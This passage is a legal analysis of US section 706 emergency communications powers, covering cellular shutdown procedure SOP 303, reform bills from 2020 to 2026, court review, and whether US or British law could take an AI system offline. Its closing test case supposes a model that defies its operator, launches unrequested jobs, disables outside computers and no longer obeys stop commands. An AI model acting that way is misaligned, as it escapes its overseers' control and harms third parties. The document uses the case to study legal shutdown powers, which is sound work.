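| **Closing a facility** | Available | Available |
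| **Government use or control** | Available | Available |

### Whether the internet is wire communication

The power to close cables depends on the statutory definition of wire communication, which easily covers a fibre-optic line carrying internet traffic. Courts have also applied the Act's wording to technology that Congress did not have in mind in 1934. In *United States v. Southwestern Cable* (1968), the Supreme Court held that cable television systems were engaged in interstate communication by wire.

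The best evidence that internet service counts as wire communication under section 706 comes from *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), in which the cable company Comcast challenged an FCC order about how it managed its customers' traffic. Comcast conceded that its internet service was communication by wire and won on other grounds. A provider resisting a closure under section 706 would have trouble arguing that the same service was not wire communication.

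The distinction between telecommunications and information services does not help the provider much either. Congress added it in 1996, more than 50 years after writing the wire power, to decide which companies the FCC could regulate as common carriers. Congress also defined an information service as one offered "via telecommunications", so an information service must use transmission. The wires and routers that carry it are wire facilities whichever label applies to the service.

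The FCC changed that label several times. It treated broadband as an information service until 2015, as a telecommunications service until 2018, and as an information service again until 2024, when it tried to return to the telecommunications label and restore net neutrality rules. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the 2024 change on 2 January 2025 (*In re MCP No. 185*). Judge Richard Griffin wrote that providers offer customers the "capability" of retrieving information stored elsewhere, which is enough to make broadband an information service. The court also held that the FCC could not regulate mobile broadband as a common carrier service.

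Griffin's ruling on whether broadband providers are common carriers does not affect the President's power to close their facilities, which applies whether or not they are carriers. Griffin quotes the FCC's definition, which describes broadband as a service "by wire or radio". Years earlier, Next TV's *Why Do Democrats Want to Let Trump Violate Net Neutrality?* had also argued that the two "kill switch" powers do not depend on how the FCC classifies broadband. It added that treating providers as common carriers would give the President explicit power to override net neutrality.

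The decision does weaken the powers that depend on regulation. A President now has less legal basis for ordering broadband providers to give some messages priority or for changing the rules they follow. This reduces the risk Opderbeck feared, that net neutrality would enlarge presidential power, but it also leaves a President less able to use FCC rules to order something milder than a shutdown.

An internet provider could also use the litigation to argue against a closure. Before the final ruling, another panel of the same court temporarily blocked the FCC's order because it thought that regulating broadband providers as common carriers was probably a "major question", one so important that Congress must authorise the action clearly. A provider could argue that shutting down the internet under a law from 1942 is also a major question. The government would reply that Congress could hardly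 have been clearer than "any facility or station for wire communication", and that it gave this power to the President himself, not to an agency.

The provider could also point out that Griffin did not defer to the FCC's reading of the Act, because the Supreme Court had ended that kind of deference in 2024. A judge in a section 706 case would also decide independently what counts as a wire facility, even if the judge then deferred to the President on whether closing it was necessary.

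### Opderbeck's alternative

Opderbeck wanted Congress to state the President's emergency powers expressly and limit them. In a 2013 article, he proposed judging a measure by its type and the layer of the network it affects. Engineers commonly describe the internet in layers, with cables and routers at the bottom, the systems that address and direct traffic above them, and the content people exchange at the top. Disconnecting one infected machine is a different kind of act from blocking a news site, even if a President orders both for the same reason.

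His earlier article explains how courts might apply such a scheme. They should defer broadly to a President who shuts down a nuclear power plant infected with malicious software, because the order affects a physical asset and lives are at risk. They should be much stricter if the President closes major routing hubs to protect the electricity grid, because that also stops ordinary email and web traffic. In either case the President could act at once, but Congress and the courts would review the measure soon afterwards.

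This is a better test than the one in section 706, which does not require considering how many bystanders would lose their connections. It would be hard to apply in the first hours of an attack, when a judge would know little about what the hubs carried or whether a narrower order would work. A President could also do most of the damage before any review began.

Opderbeck's suggestion that an international body should eventually review measures that interrupt global traffic is less convincing. He argues that Congress perhaps cannot authorise one President to control a network in which many countries have sovereign interests. But the marine cables that Wilson seized in 1918 also carried foreign traffic, and Congress had expressly authorised him to take them. A President also seems very unlikely to accept foreign review of a national security decision.

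### Standard Operating Procedure 303

While Congress argued about powers that nobody had used on the internet, the government already had a procedure for cutting off mobile phones. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials worried that terrorists might use phones to set off explosives, and authorities in New York switched off mobile service in four road tunnels without warning the phone companies or the public. The confusion led the federal government to adopt Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303) in March 2006.

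A government review of 2006–07 described how it works. A state's homeland security adviser, the adviser's representative or the Department of Homeland Security's operations centre decides to request a shutdown. The request goes to the National Coordinating Center, a federal office that works with the phone companies. The centre checks that the request is genuine and asks a set of questions to decide whether a shutdown is necessary. It then notifies the companies in the area. A similar process restores service when the danger has passed.

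A request can cover a single tunnel or bridge, or a much larger area. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said in its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff's Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* that SOP 303 could apply to "an entire metropolitan region". It argued that a shutdown on that scale would threaten public safety as well as free speech, because people in danger could not call for help.

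Few people paid attention to such shutdowns until August 2011. In the same week as the English riots, the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) expected a protest in San Francisco over a fatal shooting by one of its police officers. BART switched off the equipment that carried mobile signals in several underground stations for about three hours. It acted on its own, without going through SOP 303, to stop protesters from coordinating rather than to prevent a bombing.

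The FCC asked for public comments on shutdowns of this kind. In its *Wireless Shutdown Comments*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, told the agency that courts had consistently found it unlawful for state and local authorities to interrupt phone service. It also argued that the Communications Act generally prohibits carriers from interrupting wireless service. If that is right, a carrier that cuts service at the government's informal request takes a legal risk.

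In July 2012, EPIC asked the Department of Homeland Security under the Freedom of Information Act for SOP 303 and the list of questions that officials ask before a shutdown. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* records EPIC's complaints that the department had not searched properly, had missed a deadline and was withholding documents unlawfully. The department eventually produced a copy with most of the text blacked out. According to Midpage (2015), the department argued that someone who knew the verification steps could impersonate an official, defeat the procedure and set off a bomb.

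A trial judge ordered the department to disclose SOP 303 in November 2013, partly because it could not identify anyone whom disclosure would endanger. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed that order in February 2015. The Justice Department's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015) explains that the judges regarded preventing crime and keeping people safe as law enforcement purposes, so SOP 303 fell within an exemption for law enforcement records. They also held that the government did not have to name the people at risk. Justia's *Electronic Privacy Info. v. DHS* (2015) adds that the court thought "much if not all" of the document was exempt. The court sent the case back to the trial judge, who issued another opinion in July 2016.

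The case was about secrecy, so the judges did not decide whether the government may lawfully shut down a mobile network. The public descriptions of SOP 303 cite no statute that would force a company to comply, though the blacked-out text may, and Midpage calls the process voluntary. Section 706(c) is the obvious candidate for compelling a company that refused, since it covers radio and a President can use it in peacetime. But a state homeland security adviser can start the SOP 303 process with a request, whereas section 706(c) would ordinarily require a presidential proclamation before anyone could order a phone mast shut down.

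## Fear of abuse and attempts to narrow section 706, 2020 to 2026

During the kill switch debate of 2010, senators worried that the President might lack the power to respond to a foreign cyberattack. Ten years later, most people writing about section 706 feared that a President would use it against opponents at home. The section had not changed, but governments abroad had made internet shutdowns routine, and fewer people in Washington trusted Presidents to show restraint.

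Jessica Rosenworcel, then a Democratic member of the FCC, warned about abuse of section 706 in a speech on 28 January 2020. Next TV reports that she cited 122 internet shutdowns in 21 countries the year before. She said an American President who wanted to shut down the internet, or "selectively cut off a service", needed only an opinion from the Attorney General that section 706 allowed it. She argued that past Presidents had held back because of "unspoken norms", but that Washington was breaking norms all the time.

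This is too simple as a matter of law, because section 706 does not mention the Attorney General, whose opinion could not replace the President's proclamation and would not bind a judge. In practice, officials follow the Attorney General's reading of a statute, and few phone companies would defy an order backed by the Attorney General's opinion. Such opinions can also interpret the President's powers broadly. In 1941 Fahy advised that Roosevelt could control the cables without any statute. Rosenworcel was right that the President's lawyers would decide first, and that a court would get involved only after the network was down.

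She wanted the government to write a formal policy on shutdowns. Members of Congress instead introduced two rival bills that autumn to change the law.

### A shutdown that expires in 48 hours

Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, proposed the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020* in the House of Representatives. The bill would have kept all the President's powers under section 706 and put the same limits on each, including the priority power in subsection (a).

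The President would still have needed a war, a proclamation or whatever else the relevant subsection required. There would also have had to be an "imminent and specific threat" to national security or to people's lives. The action would have had to be necessary to counter that threat, narrowly tailored to doing so, and the least restrictive means available. American courts use the last two tests when they review laws that restrict free speech, so judges would have known how to apply them. The bill required the action to be necessary in fact, whereas under the present section the test is only whether the President "deems" it necessary.

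The President would have to send written notice before acting or within 12 hours afterwards. The notice would go to the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate, the Vice President, heads of departments and intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the FCC's commissioners. It would have to describe the emergency, the area and types of network affected, and how the action met the new standard, and list everyone who had received an order. The notice would also be made public, but the President could withhold classified passages, or those whose release would endanger life, for up to 180 days after the action ended.

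Without this notice, the order would lapse 12 hours after the President acted. With it, the order would lapse 48 hours after the third of the four congressional leaders received the notice, unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving the order. This period paused while an approval resolution was awaiting the President's decision. If one chamber was away and could not practicably return in time, the leaders could extend the period, but only if all four agreed to do so and agreed that the action was necessary. Approval needed three-fifths of the members of each chamber, including at least a quarter of the members of the second-largest party. If Congress did not approve the order, the President could not repeat it or issue a similar one unless a completely separate emergency arose.

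This design avoided the problem that *INS v. Chadha* had created, because a closure would end if Congress took no action. Under the present wire power, Congress can probably end a closure only by passing a law over the President's veto.

The weakness is that a minority of 41 senators could force a network back on, even during the attack that led the President to close it. The problem would be worse if an attack kept Congress from meeting, since the order would lapse unless all four leaders could be reached and agreed. The sponsors could reply that in most emergencies serious enough to justify a shutdown, the order would win broad support within two days.

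The bill would have required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to report within 90 days of any use of the power on whether the President had followed the rules and what harm the action had done. Within six months of the bill's enactment, the GAO would also have had to predict the effects of a shutdown on emergency services, the economy and civil liberties, among other things, even if no President had used the power.

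The bill would provide less compensation than its sponsors describe. The Office of Rep. Eshoo's *Section-by-Section Summary* says providers and their customers would be compensated for losses from any action under section 706. Under the bill, the government would pay a provider when it used or controlled the provider's facilities, as it must now, and would also pay for harm to customers. The provider would receive the customers' money and have 60 days to pass it on. The bill does not cover a provider's own losses when the President closes it without using or controlling its facilities.

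The bill would have protected companies from lawsuits for complying with an order, but only if the President had acted lawfully and the company restored service as soon as reasonably feasible. A company that obeyed an unlawful order would have had no protection under this clause, so companies would have had a reason to check that an order was lawful before shutting anything down.

### Repeal

A month earlier, Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters had introduced the much shorter *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020*. It would have deleted subsections (c) to (g), which include the powers to close or take over radio stations and wire facilities. It would also have deleted a clause in another section, derived from the licence condition of 1912, that makes every radio licence subject to the President's right of use or control.

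The bill left subsection (a) in place, so a President could still have ordered carriers to give some messages priority during a war. Eshoo's bill, which looks milder, would have limited that power too.

Both bills died with that Congress. Eshoo's went to two House committees and no further, according to LegiScan's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act of 2020* (2020), and the Senate bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020* (2020).

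In 2024, Paul revived the repeal by copying it into the REPUBLIC Act, a wider bill on emergency powers. Under the version the Senate Homeland Security committee approved, a national emergency would end after 30 days unless Congress voted to continue it. If Congress physically could not meet, the 30 days would start when it next convened, a safeguard missing from Eshoo's bill. The committee approved the bill by 13 votes to 1, according to *ICYMI*, published by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group that supported the bill. But the committee did not file its report until 19 December 2024, and the bill expired with that Congress two weeks later.

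That report, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Reforming Emergency Powers to Uphold the Balances and Limitations Inherent in the Constitution* (2024), justified repeal by calling the powers outdated, unneeded "given their lack of recent use" and open to enormous abuse. Lack of use is a weak argument, because a country hopes never to need its emergency powers. The committee also wrongly wrote that the bill repealed subsections (a) to (d), but the U.S. Congress text of the bill again removes only (c) to (g).

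Paul overstated the power as well. He told colleagues at a 2024 hearing that it let a President "conduct email surveillance" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Dr. Paul Highlights Abuses of Presidential Emergency Powers*). Section 706 does not mention surveillance. A government department that took over an email provider's lines could read the messages more easily, but it would still have to obey the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the wiretapping laws.

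In September 2025 Representative Brendan Boyle and 15 other Democrats proposed a smaller change in the *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025). According to the text on Congress.wiki, the President would have to proclaim under subsection (d) that "a national emergency exists by virtue of" a state or threat of war. That wording would settle the doubt about whether the National Emergencies Act applies to the power over wire communications. The bill would also expand the reports Presidents must send Congress during an emergency.

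| Bill | Closure and takeover powers | Priority power in (a) | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act, 2020** | Kept, with a 48-hour limit unless Congress approves | Same limits | Died in committee |
| **Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, 2020** | Repealed | Unchanged | Died in committee |
| **REPUBLIC Act, 2024** | Repealed | Unchanged | Passed committee, then expired |
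| **Congressional Power of the Purse Act, 2025** | Kept, but tied to a declared national emergency | Unchanged | Sent to House committees |

Some Republicans also wanted limits. In August 2025 Paul Gosar of Arizona drafted an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), the House's annual defence bill, to stop the President from spending federal money to use subsection (c) or (d). In August 2026 Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026) in the House. It revives the idea that emergency powers should lapse after 30 days unless Congress approves both the emergency and the particular power. The Act would put an end date on radio closures under section 706, which now have none. It would cover wire closures only if a court agreed that the National Emergencies Act applies to them.

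### Slowing traffic instead of stopping it

Conaty thinks the closure powers have distracted people from the priority power. He made this argument in a 2025 article in the *Federal Communications Law Journal* and summarised it for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. He began with Turkey in March 2025, where the government sharply limited access to WhatsApp, TikTok and X as protests spread after police arrested the mayor of Istanbul. Conaty asked whether an American President could do something similar without using the closure powers.

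Conaty fears that a President at war could use subsection (a) to degrade platforms the government considered hostile, or to slow the data centres that run them. Carriers would have little reason to refuse, because they are immune from liability for obeying. The courts might not help, since the few relevant cases are old and deferential. Conaty also told the Boston public broadcaster GBH that the FCC's net neutrality rules could extend the meaning of "carrier" to internet providers.

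The danger is real but smaller than he suggests. The power lets a President put some messages ahead of others, so slowing one platform would require declaring nearly everything else essential. Even then, the platform would slow only when the network was congested. The orders must also go to carriers. Data centres do not ordinarily count as carriers and, since the Sixth Circuit's decision, neither do broadband providers. Slowing traffic would still be easier to hide than a shutdown, because users of a slow website would probably blame the website.

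He proposes three changes to subsection (a):

- define "war" by reference to the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which limits how long a President can keep troops in combat without Congress's approval
- add a ban on censorship like the one in section 326 of the Communications Act, which stops the FCC from interfering with free speech on the radio
- let companies appeal quickly to the federal appeals court in Washington, as radio licence holders can under section 402(b)

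The definition of war would need care, because the Resolution does not define the word. One part refers to declared wars, conflicts that Congress has authorised and attacks on the United States, but its reporting rules cover any "hostilities" involving American forces. If a court used the "hostilities" test, a President could give priority orders during a minor air campaign, and Conaty's reform would have widened the power. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, argues that the Resolution has done little to restrain Presidents and works mainly as a minimal reporting requirement.

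The other two changes are more promising, and Congress could also apply them to closures. A censorship ban would give judges a rule to enforce other than the President's view of military need, and requiring challenges to go to one court would save a company days of arguing over where to sue.

Conaty told GBH that he knew of no current effort to reform the section. He had missed the REPUBLIC Act, although the repeal it proposed would not have covered the subsection that worries him.

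### The threat as leverage

Joyce, the telecommunications lawyer, returned to the subject in JURIST in December 2025 after reading about wartime internet shutdowns in Russia. He wrote that a President might not need to use section 706. A President who disliked a broadcaster's coverage could call it a threat to national security and warn mobile companies that they would lose their networks if they carried it. Joyce took the possibility seriously because President Trump had asked the FCC's chairman that September to revoke the licences of television networks that gave him bad press. Similar threats during the election campaign had already led Wheeler (2024), a former FCC chairman, to urge Congress to specify when a President could use the emergency powers.

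This abuse is more likely than a national blackout, which would also cut off the President's own supporters. A private warning requires no proclamation, costs nothing and leaves no order for a court to strike down. None of the reform bills deals with threats directly, although repealing the power would remove one that a President could threaten to use.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the First Amendment bars officials from using threats to coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. But coercion is hard to prove. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court rejected a suit by social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts, because they had not shown that the pressure was likely to cause them future harm. A broadcaster dropped by a phone company would face the same difficulty if the company said the decision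 was its own.

### Would a judge question the emergency?

A company closed under section 706 today would find it hardest to argue that there was no emergency, as *Dakota Central* showed in 1919. Recent cases on the Alien Enemies Act suggest how it might overcome that difficulty.

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the President detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion". In March 2025 Trump invoked it against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. J.G.G.* that the detainees could ask a court to decide what the law meant and whether it was constitutional. In May 2025 Fernando Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, accepted Trump's account of what the gang had done but ruled that it did not amount to an invasion or incursion. Stephanie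 Haines, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, upheld the proclamation the same month. A Fifth Circuit panel sided with detainees in September 2025, but the full court set that decision aside to rehear the case.

Rodriguez's approach would suit a company closed under subsection (d) because the company would not have to dispute any secret intelligence. It could accept every fact in the proclamation and argue that those facts amounted to a crime or an accident, and so could not be a threat of war.

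The wording of section 706 makes such a challenge harder. The Alien Enemies Act requires an actual or threatened invasion as well as a proclamation, but subsection (d) applies "upon proclamation" that a state or threat of war exists, so government lawyers could argue that the proclamation is enough. Subsection (c) is worse for a challenger, because almost any serious event could probably count as an "other national emergency".

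### What the words allow

Judges are much more willing to decide whether a statute permits what the President has done. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped Truman from running the country's steel mills, which he had seized to prevent a strike during the Korean War. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had rejected such a power five years earlier. In a concurring opinion that later courts have adopted, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the President acts against its will.

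Congress has expressly authorized the President to close a telephone exchange after a proper proclamation, so *Youngstown* would help the government defend such an order. It would help a company challenge an order that went beyond section 706, such as one closing a business that has no radio station or wire facility.

More recent emergency cases follow a similar pattern. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), which the Senate committee cited in its REPUBLIC Act report, the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules during an emergency did not cover cancelling the debts. The Court did not question the covid-19 emergency itself.

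The Court did the same with Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President who has declared an emergency "regulate" imports. The justices held, by six votes to three, that this does not include taxing them. They did not rule on whether the emergencies Trump had declared were genuine. Chief Justice John Roberts and two others in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, and refused to make an exception for emergency laws. An internet provider could therefore rely on the doctrine more confidently than before.

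The tariff ruling would help the provider less against an order to close its facilities, because section 706 includes the word "closing", while the economic powers law never mentions tariffs. The ruling would be more useful against an order that went beyond the actions listed in section 706, such as one telling a company to delete data or rewrite its software. It would also help a company that disputed whether its computers were a wire facility.

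A President who lost a court case about section 706 might turn to another statute, as Trump did with tariffs. Bloomberg Government's *Tariffs Are Becoming Congress's Problem* (2026) reports that after the tariff ruling he signed an order for a 10 per cent global tariff under a different law, and said the next day that he would raise it to 15 per cent.

### Free speech and the cost of waiting

The First Amendment still applies after a valid proclamation. If the President closed a television station because of its reporting, a court would treat the order as punishment for a viewpoint, which the government can almost never justify. An order closing a network to stop malicious software would face a more lenient test because it would not depend on what anyone was saying. The government would have to show that the order served an important purpose and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.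 An order that cut off a whole city to isolate one building would be hard to defend under that test.

In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld, on national security grounds, a law that banned TikTok, a video app with 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices gave weight to the government's prediction that China could exploit users' data. But Congress had studied the danger before passing the law, and the law gave the company 270 days to find a buyer. A President who shut down a network overnight would have no such record to present in court.

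For a company that has been shut down, the timing of a court's ruling matters as much as the law. The steel companies won in *Youngstown* within eight weeks, but the tariffs stayed in force for about a year before the Supreme Court ended them. The Senate committee cited an appeals court's decision to keep blocking Trump's use of emergency powers to build a border wall, but did not mention that the Supreme Court let construction continue later that month.

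Courts can move faster if waiting would cause permanent harm. In April 2025 the Supreme Court issued an order in the middle of the night to stop the government from deporting a group of Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act. Courts rarely count lost revenue as permanent harm, since the government might repay it later, but they do count even a brief loss of free speech. It would therefore probably help a provider that had been shut down to sue alongside customers who had lost their means of speaking.

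### The case for keeping a broad power

Eshoo wanted to narrow the President's power to shut down communications, but her office accepted in *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act* that a President might need it one day, especially as infrastructure and everyday devices become more connected. She objected to leaving the decision to one person. If a shutdown was ever necessary, she said in a statement quoted by MeriTalk, "the representatives of the people" should decide how far it went.

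A defender of the present law could further argue that Congress cannot predict the next emergency, and that the more precisely it describes one, the more likely the power is to fail to cover the emergency that happens. The wire power of 1942 can reach internet cables only because Congress wrote it in general terms. A requirement to prove a "specific" threat could also delay the President in the first hours of an attack, when nobody knows where it came from or what it will hit next.

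Repeal also carries the risk that a President facing a disaster without section 706 would act anyway and claim inherent power as commander in chief, as Fahy advised in 1941. *Youngstown* suggests that the President would eventually lose in court, particularly if Congress had just taken the power away. Until then, there would be no set penalties, compensation formula or rule about when the closure had to end.

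Peters argued that repeal would not prevent the government from "effectively responding to actual emergencies or attacks", according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Peters and Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Unplug Internet 'Kill Switch' and Protect Civil Liberties*. He did not name the law the government would use to disconnect a company that refused to cooperate. Eshoo's approach handles that case better, because the President could still act within minutes and would need Congress's approval only to continue. A longer limit, perhaps a week, and a simple majority vote would make it less likely that a minority could end a shutdown too soon, and would still prevent a President from keeping a network closed indefinitely.

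## Could either law take an AI system offline? The analysis since 2024

While members of Congress debated whether to narrow section 706, lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI considered whether a President could use it on AI. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) looked for existing laws that might let the government track and license advanced chips and the training and release of the most capable models. They thought a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, and they included some laws they did not expect anyone to use.

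### Whether a server is a "device"

Their reading of section 706 depends on the word "device" in subsection (c), the radio power. The President may close any device that can emit radio waves between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Computers emit such waves, and Bullock and colleagues thought the word could arguably cover most of the computers, servers and data centres that companies use to build and run AI. A President who could close those machines could in effect license their use, by letting only approved companies keep them running.

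They thought the power would reach only machines running AI systems "capable of aiding navigation". It might not cover servers that send and receive data through optical fibre, or future devices that work above 100 gigahertz. They rated the power "unlikely to be used".

That rating concerns a standing licensing scheme. A President facing one dangerous system would want to shut down particular machines for a few days, which is much closer to what Congress had in mind. The rating therefore does not settle whether the power could work in an emergency, which depends on the statute's text.

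The navigational wording is a bigger obstacle than the memorandum suggests. Bullock and colleagues apply it to what the AI system can do, so a model that can plan a route might qualify. The clause's literal wording partly supports this reading, because it does not expressly say that a device's usefulness for navigation must come from its radio waves. But "beyond five miles" makes sense only for a signal that fades with distance, and distance does not affect a chatbot's directions. An editors' note to the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* describes the 1951 amendment as covering radio facilities that "might be useful to an enemy for navigational purposes". On that reading, a server almost certainly fails the test.

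The doubts about fibre and frequency matter less. A device only has to be capable of emitting some electromagnetic radiation within the range, and the electronics in any server do that, even if its data leaves by optical fibre as light at roughly 200,000 gigahertz, far above the ceiling. Without the navigational condition, subsection (c) would therefore cover a server connected by fibre.

The memorandum does not discuss the wire power in subsection (d), which suits a data centre connected by fibre much better but requires a war or a threat of war.

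### What later writers have added

Lawyers seem to have published little since 2024 that applies section 706 directly to an AI system. The closest debate is about whether the FCC can override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that the agency evaluate whether those laws interfere with its work under the Communications Act. TechFreedom (2025), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, replied that courts would not let the FCC override state AI laws that do not directly affect communications networks. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, from Public Knowledge, a consumer group that often favours regulation, also concludes that the FCC cannot preempt them.

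Both groups were writing about state law, but their argument also applies to the President's powers. If the FCC has no authority over AI models, the President cannot use section 706 to write rules for them and can only close a facility or take it over.

The argument could weaken the closure power too, because the definition of wire communication helps set the limits of the FCC's authority and also determines what the President can close. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), which concerned an FCC rule about what digital televisions could do with a programme after receiving it, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the FCC could not regulate receiving equipment while that equipment was not engaged in transmission. An AI developer would argue that a server working out an answer is in the same position as a television that has already received its programme.

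*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where someone could halt a running AI agent: the model itself, the agent's connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors inside them and the power supply. Different companies often control these places, and halting an agent at one may leave it active at another. The article also examines forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and none cover the servers, the processors or the electricity.

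The survey left out laws that were not written for AI, including sections 706 and 132. Those two sections might therefore fill part of the gap, if their definitions cover the computers connected to cables as well as the cables themselves.

### A test case

Suppose a developer runs a model in two data centres in the same country, joined by a fibre link, and in a third abroad. The developer rents space in all three buildings, which also hold other companies' servers. The model begins to act against its operator's instructions. It starts jobs that nobody asked for and sends requests to outside computers, and some of those computers stop working. The operator's commands no longer reliably stop the model, and no foreign state is involved.

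The developer in this case wants the model to stop, so the government's orders need to go to the companies that can still stop it, such as the owners of the buildings where it runs and the network companies whose cables run into them. Those companies have other customers to protect and may not want to act without a legal order.

### If the two data centres are in the United States

The President would want to use subsection (d), because cables connect the model to the outside world, but could not do so on these facts. A malfunctioning computer program in Virginia is neither a war nor a threat of war, however much damage it does.

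A President determined to use it might cite the model's effects abroad. If the model damaged another country's power grid, that country's government might blame the United States and threaten to retaliate, which would be a threat of war in the ordinary sense. Without such a threat, a company could challenge the proclamation using Judge Rodriguez's approach to the Alien Enemies Act. The company might well win, but probably not before the emergency was over.

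If there were a real threat of war, the next dispute would be whether a data centre is a "facility or station for wire communication". Parts of it plainly are, since the definition covers the fibre link between the two sites, the cables entering each building and the routers that direct traffic. The developer's private ownership of the link would not exempt it, because the power is not limited to carriers.

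The servers are harder to fit within the definition. The government's best argument is that they receive and deliver messages, and the definition lists receipt and delivery among the services incidental to transmission. It could also argue that the largest models usually run across many processors joined by cables, and that the signals between those processors are wire communication too. Closing those internal connections would stop the model altogether.

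The developer's best reply is that the statute covers facilities *for* wire communication, whereas a data centre uses wires to compute, just as a bank uses telephones to lend money. If servers counted, so would nearly every home and office with a computer, and after the tariff ruling a judge would want clearer statutory language before giving a President the power to close them all. The ruling on television receivers also favours the developer.

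The developer has the better argument about the servers, but winning it might not help much. The President could close the connections at both buildings and isolate the model without anyone having to decide how the law classifies servers. A government department could also take control of the network equipment and disconnect the developer while leaving the other tenants online.

Subsection (c) does not require a threat of war, so the President could use it to close mobile phone masts and satellite ground stations. But both data centres would keep running, and the model could still reach the outside world over fibre. People would lose the chatbot on their phones, along with everything else that depends on a mobile signal. The power would be useful mainly if the model was directing drones or vehicles over a mobile network, or had a satellite link as a backup.

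The best argument that section 706 could take an AI system offline is that it clearly covers the cables, and cutting them may be enough. The main objection is that the President cannot use it on those cables in peacetime, and the power available in peacetime does not cover the servers.

### Whether a $5,000 fine would be enough

The developer in the test case would probably comply even if there were no fine. The building's owner has a harder choice, because disconnecting the site could breach contracts worth far more than the basic $5,000 fine, or even the $200,000 that general sentencing law allows.

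The fine alone would therefore be a weak reason to comply, but the government could also threaten prison or ask a judge to order compliance. A company that defied the judge would risk contempt fines that grew every day. If the President's order is valid, the government does not need the company's cooperation, because the section allows it to remove equipment as well as close a facility.

Physical removal would take time and skill. Officials would need engineers who knew which cables served the model and which served a hospital. The owner's staff would know this best, so even a government with the legal right to enter would want their cooperation.

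### If the two data centres are in Britain

A British minister would find the trigger condition much easier to meet, because a model that is disabling other people's computers gives reasonable grounds for fearing a threat to public safety. The difficulty is deciding who counts as a provider.

The network companies whose cables enter the two buildings clearly do. Ofcom could restrict their right to carry traffic to and from those addresses, which would cut off the model without any argument about data centres. But a large site may buy connections from many companies, and Ofcom would have to give each of them a direction, because the model could still communicate through any company it missed.

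The owner of a data centre is a provider only if the building is an associated facility. There is a good argument that it is, because the statutory definition is broad and appears to cover both an AI service that people reach over the internet and the building that houses it.

However, this reading would also cover almost every computer that runs a website, and the examples in the Explanatory Notes all concern television. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill also treats data centres as a separate category for security regulation, which suggests that ministers did not think telecommunications law already covered them. The British argument is still stronger than the American one, because Parliament's definition centres on support for other services rather than on transmission, as Congress's does.

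If the owner is covered, Ofcom could give the most precise order available under either law. It could forbid the owner from making its facility available to this one developer, which would mean switching off the developer's machines and leaving the other tenants' machines running. A complete suspension would deny the facility to every tenant.

Offering a chatbot probably does not make the developer a provider, because other companies carry the signals, the same reasoning that excluded Gmail. But if the developer operates the fibre link between its two sites, it may provide a network. *Communications Act 2003, Section 132* (2003) applies to anyone who provides an electronic communications network, even if they do not offer it to the public, and elsewhere the Act defines providing a network to include operating one. Ofcom could therefore suspend the developer's right to run the link. The same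 reasoning might extend to the cables between its servers. If it does, a suspension would make it unlawful to keep running a model that depends on those cables.

A judge might find that last step too clever, because it would let a minister suspend any office network. It would also achieve little in the test case. A developer that has lost control of its model cannot stop it just because Ofcom has suspended a legal right. An order to the building's owner, whose staff can disconnect the machines, would be more useful.

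Ofcom could also give directions to the internet providers that serve the public. If it can restrict them from carrying one service's traffic, which is arguable, this would cut the connection between the model and their customers' computers in both directions. The model could still attack businesses that connect through other companies.

Section 132 therefore has an advantage in peacetime, because its trigger is easy to meet, its definitions are loose, and a restriction can be narrow. The best argument against using it on AI is that Parliament wrote it to control who may provide communications, so a court may refuse to extend it to computing. Section 132 also gives officials no right to enter a building and disconnect a cable if the owner refuses.

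### The four points of disconnection

The table applies both laws to the four points at which an order could take an AI system offline.

| Point | Section 706 | Section 132 |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | (c) does not cover the servers; (d) probably does not, even in wartime | Possible if the data centre is an associated facility |
| **The data centre's connections** | (d) covers the cables, but only in a war or threat of war; (c) covers only radio links | Covers the network companies that serve the building |
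| **Internet providers** | (d) covers fixed lines in a war or threat of war; (c) covers mobile and satellite stations in any national emergency | Clearly allows suspension; may allow an order to block one service |
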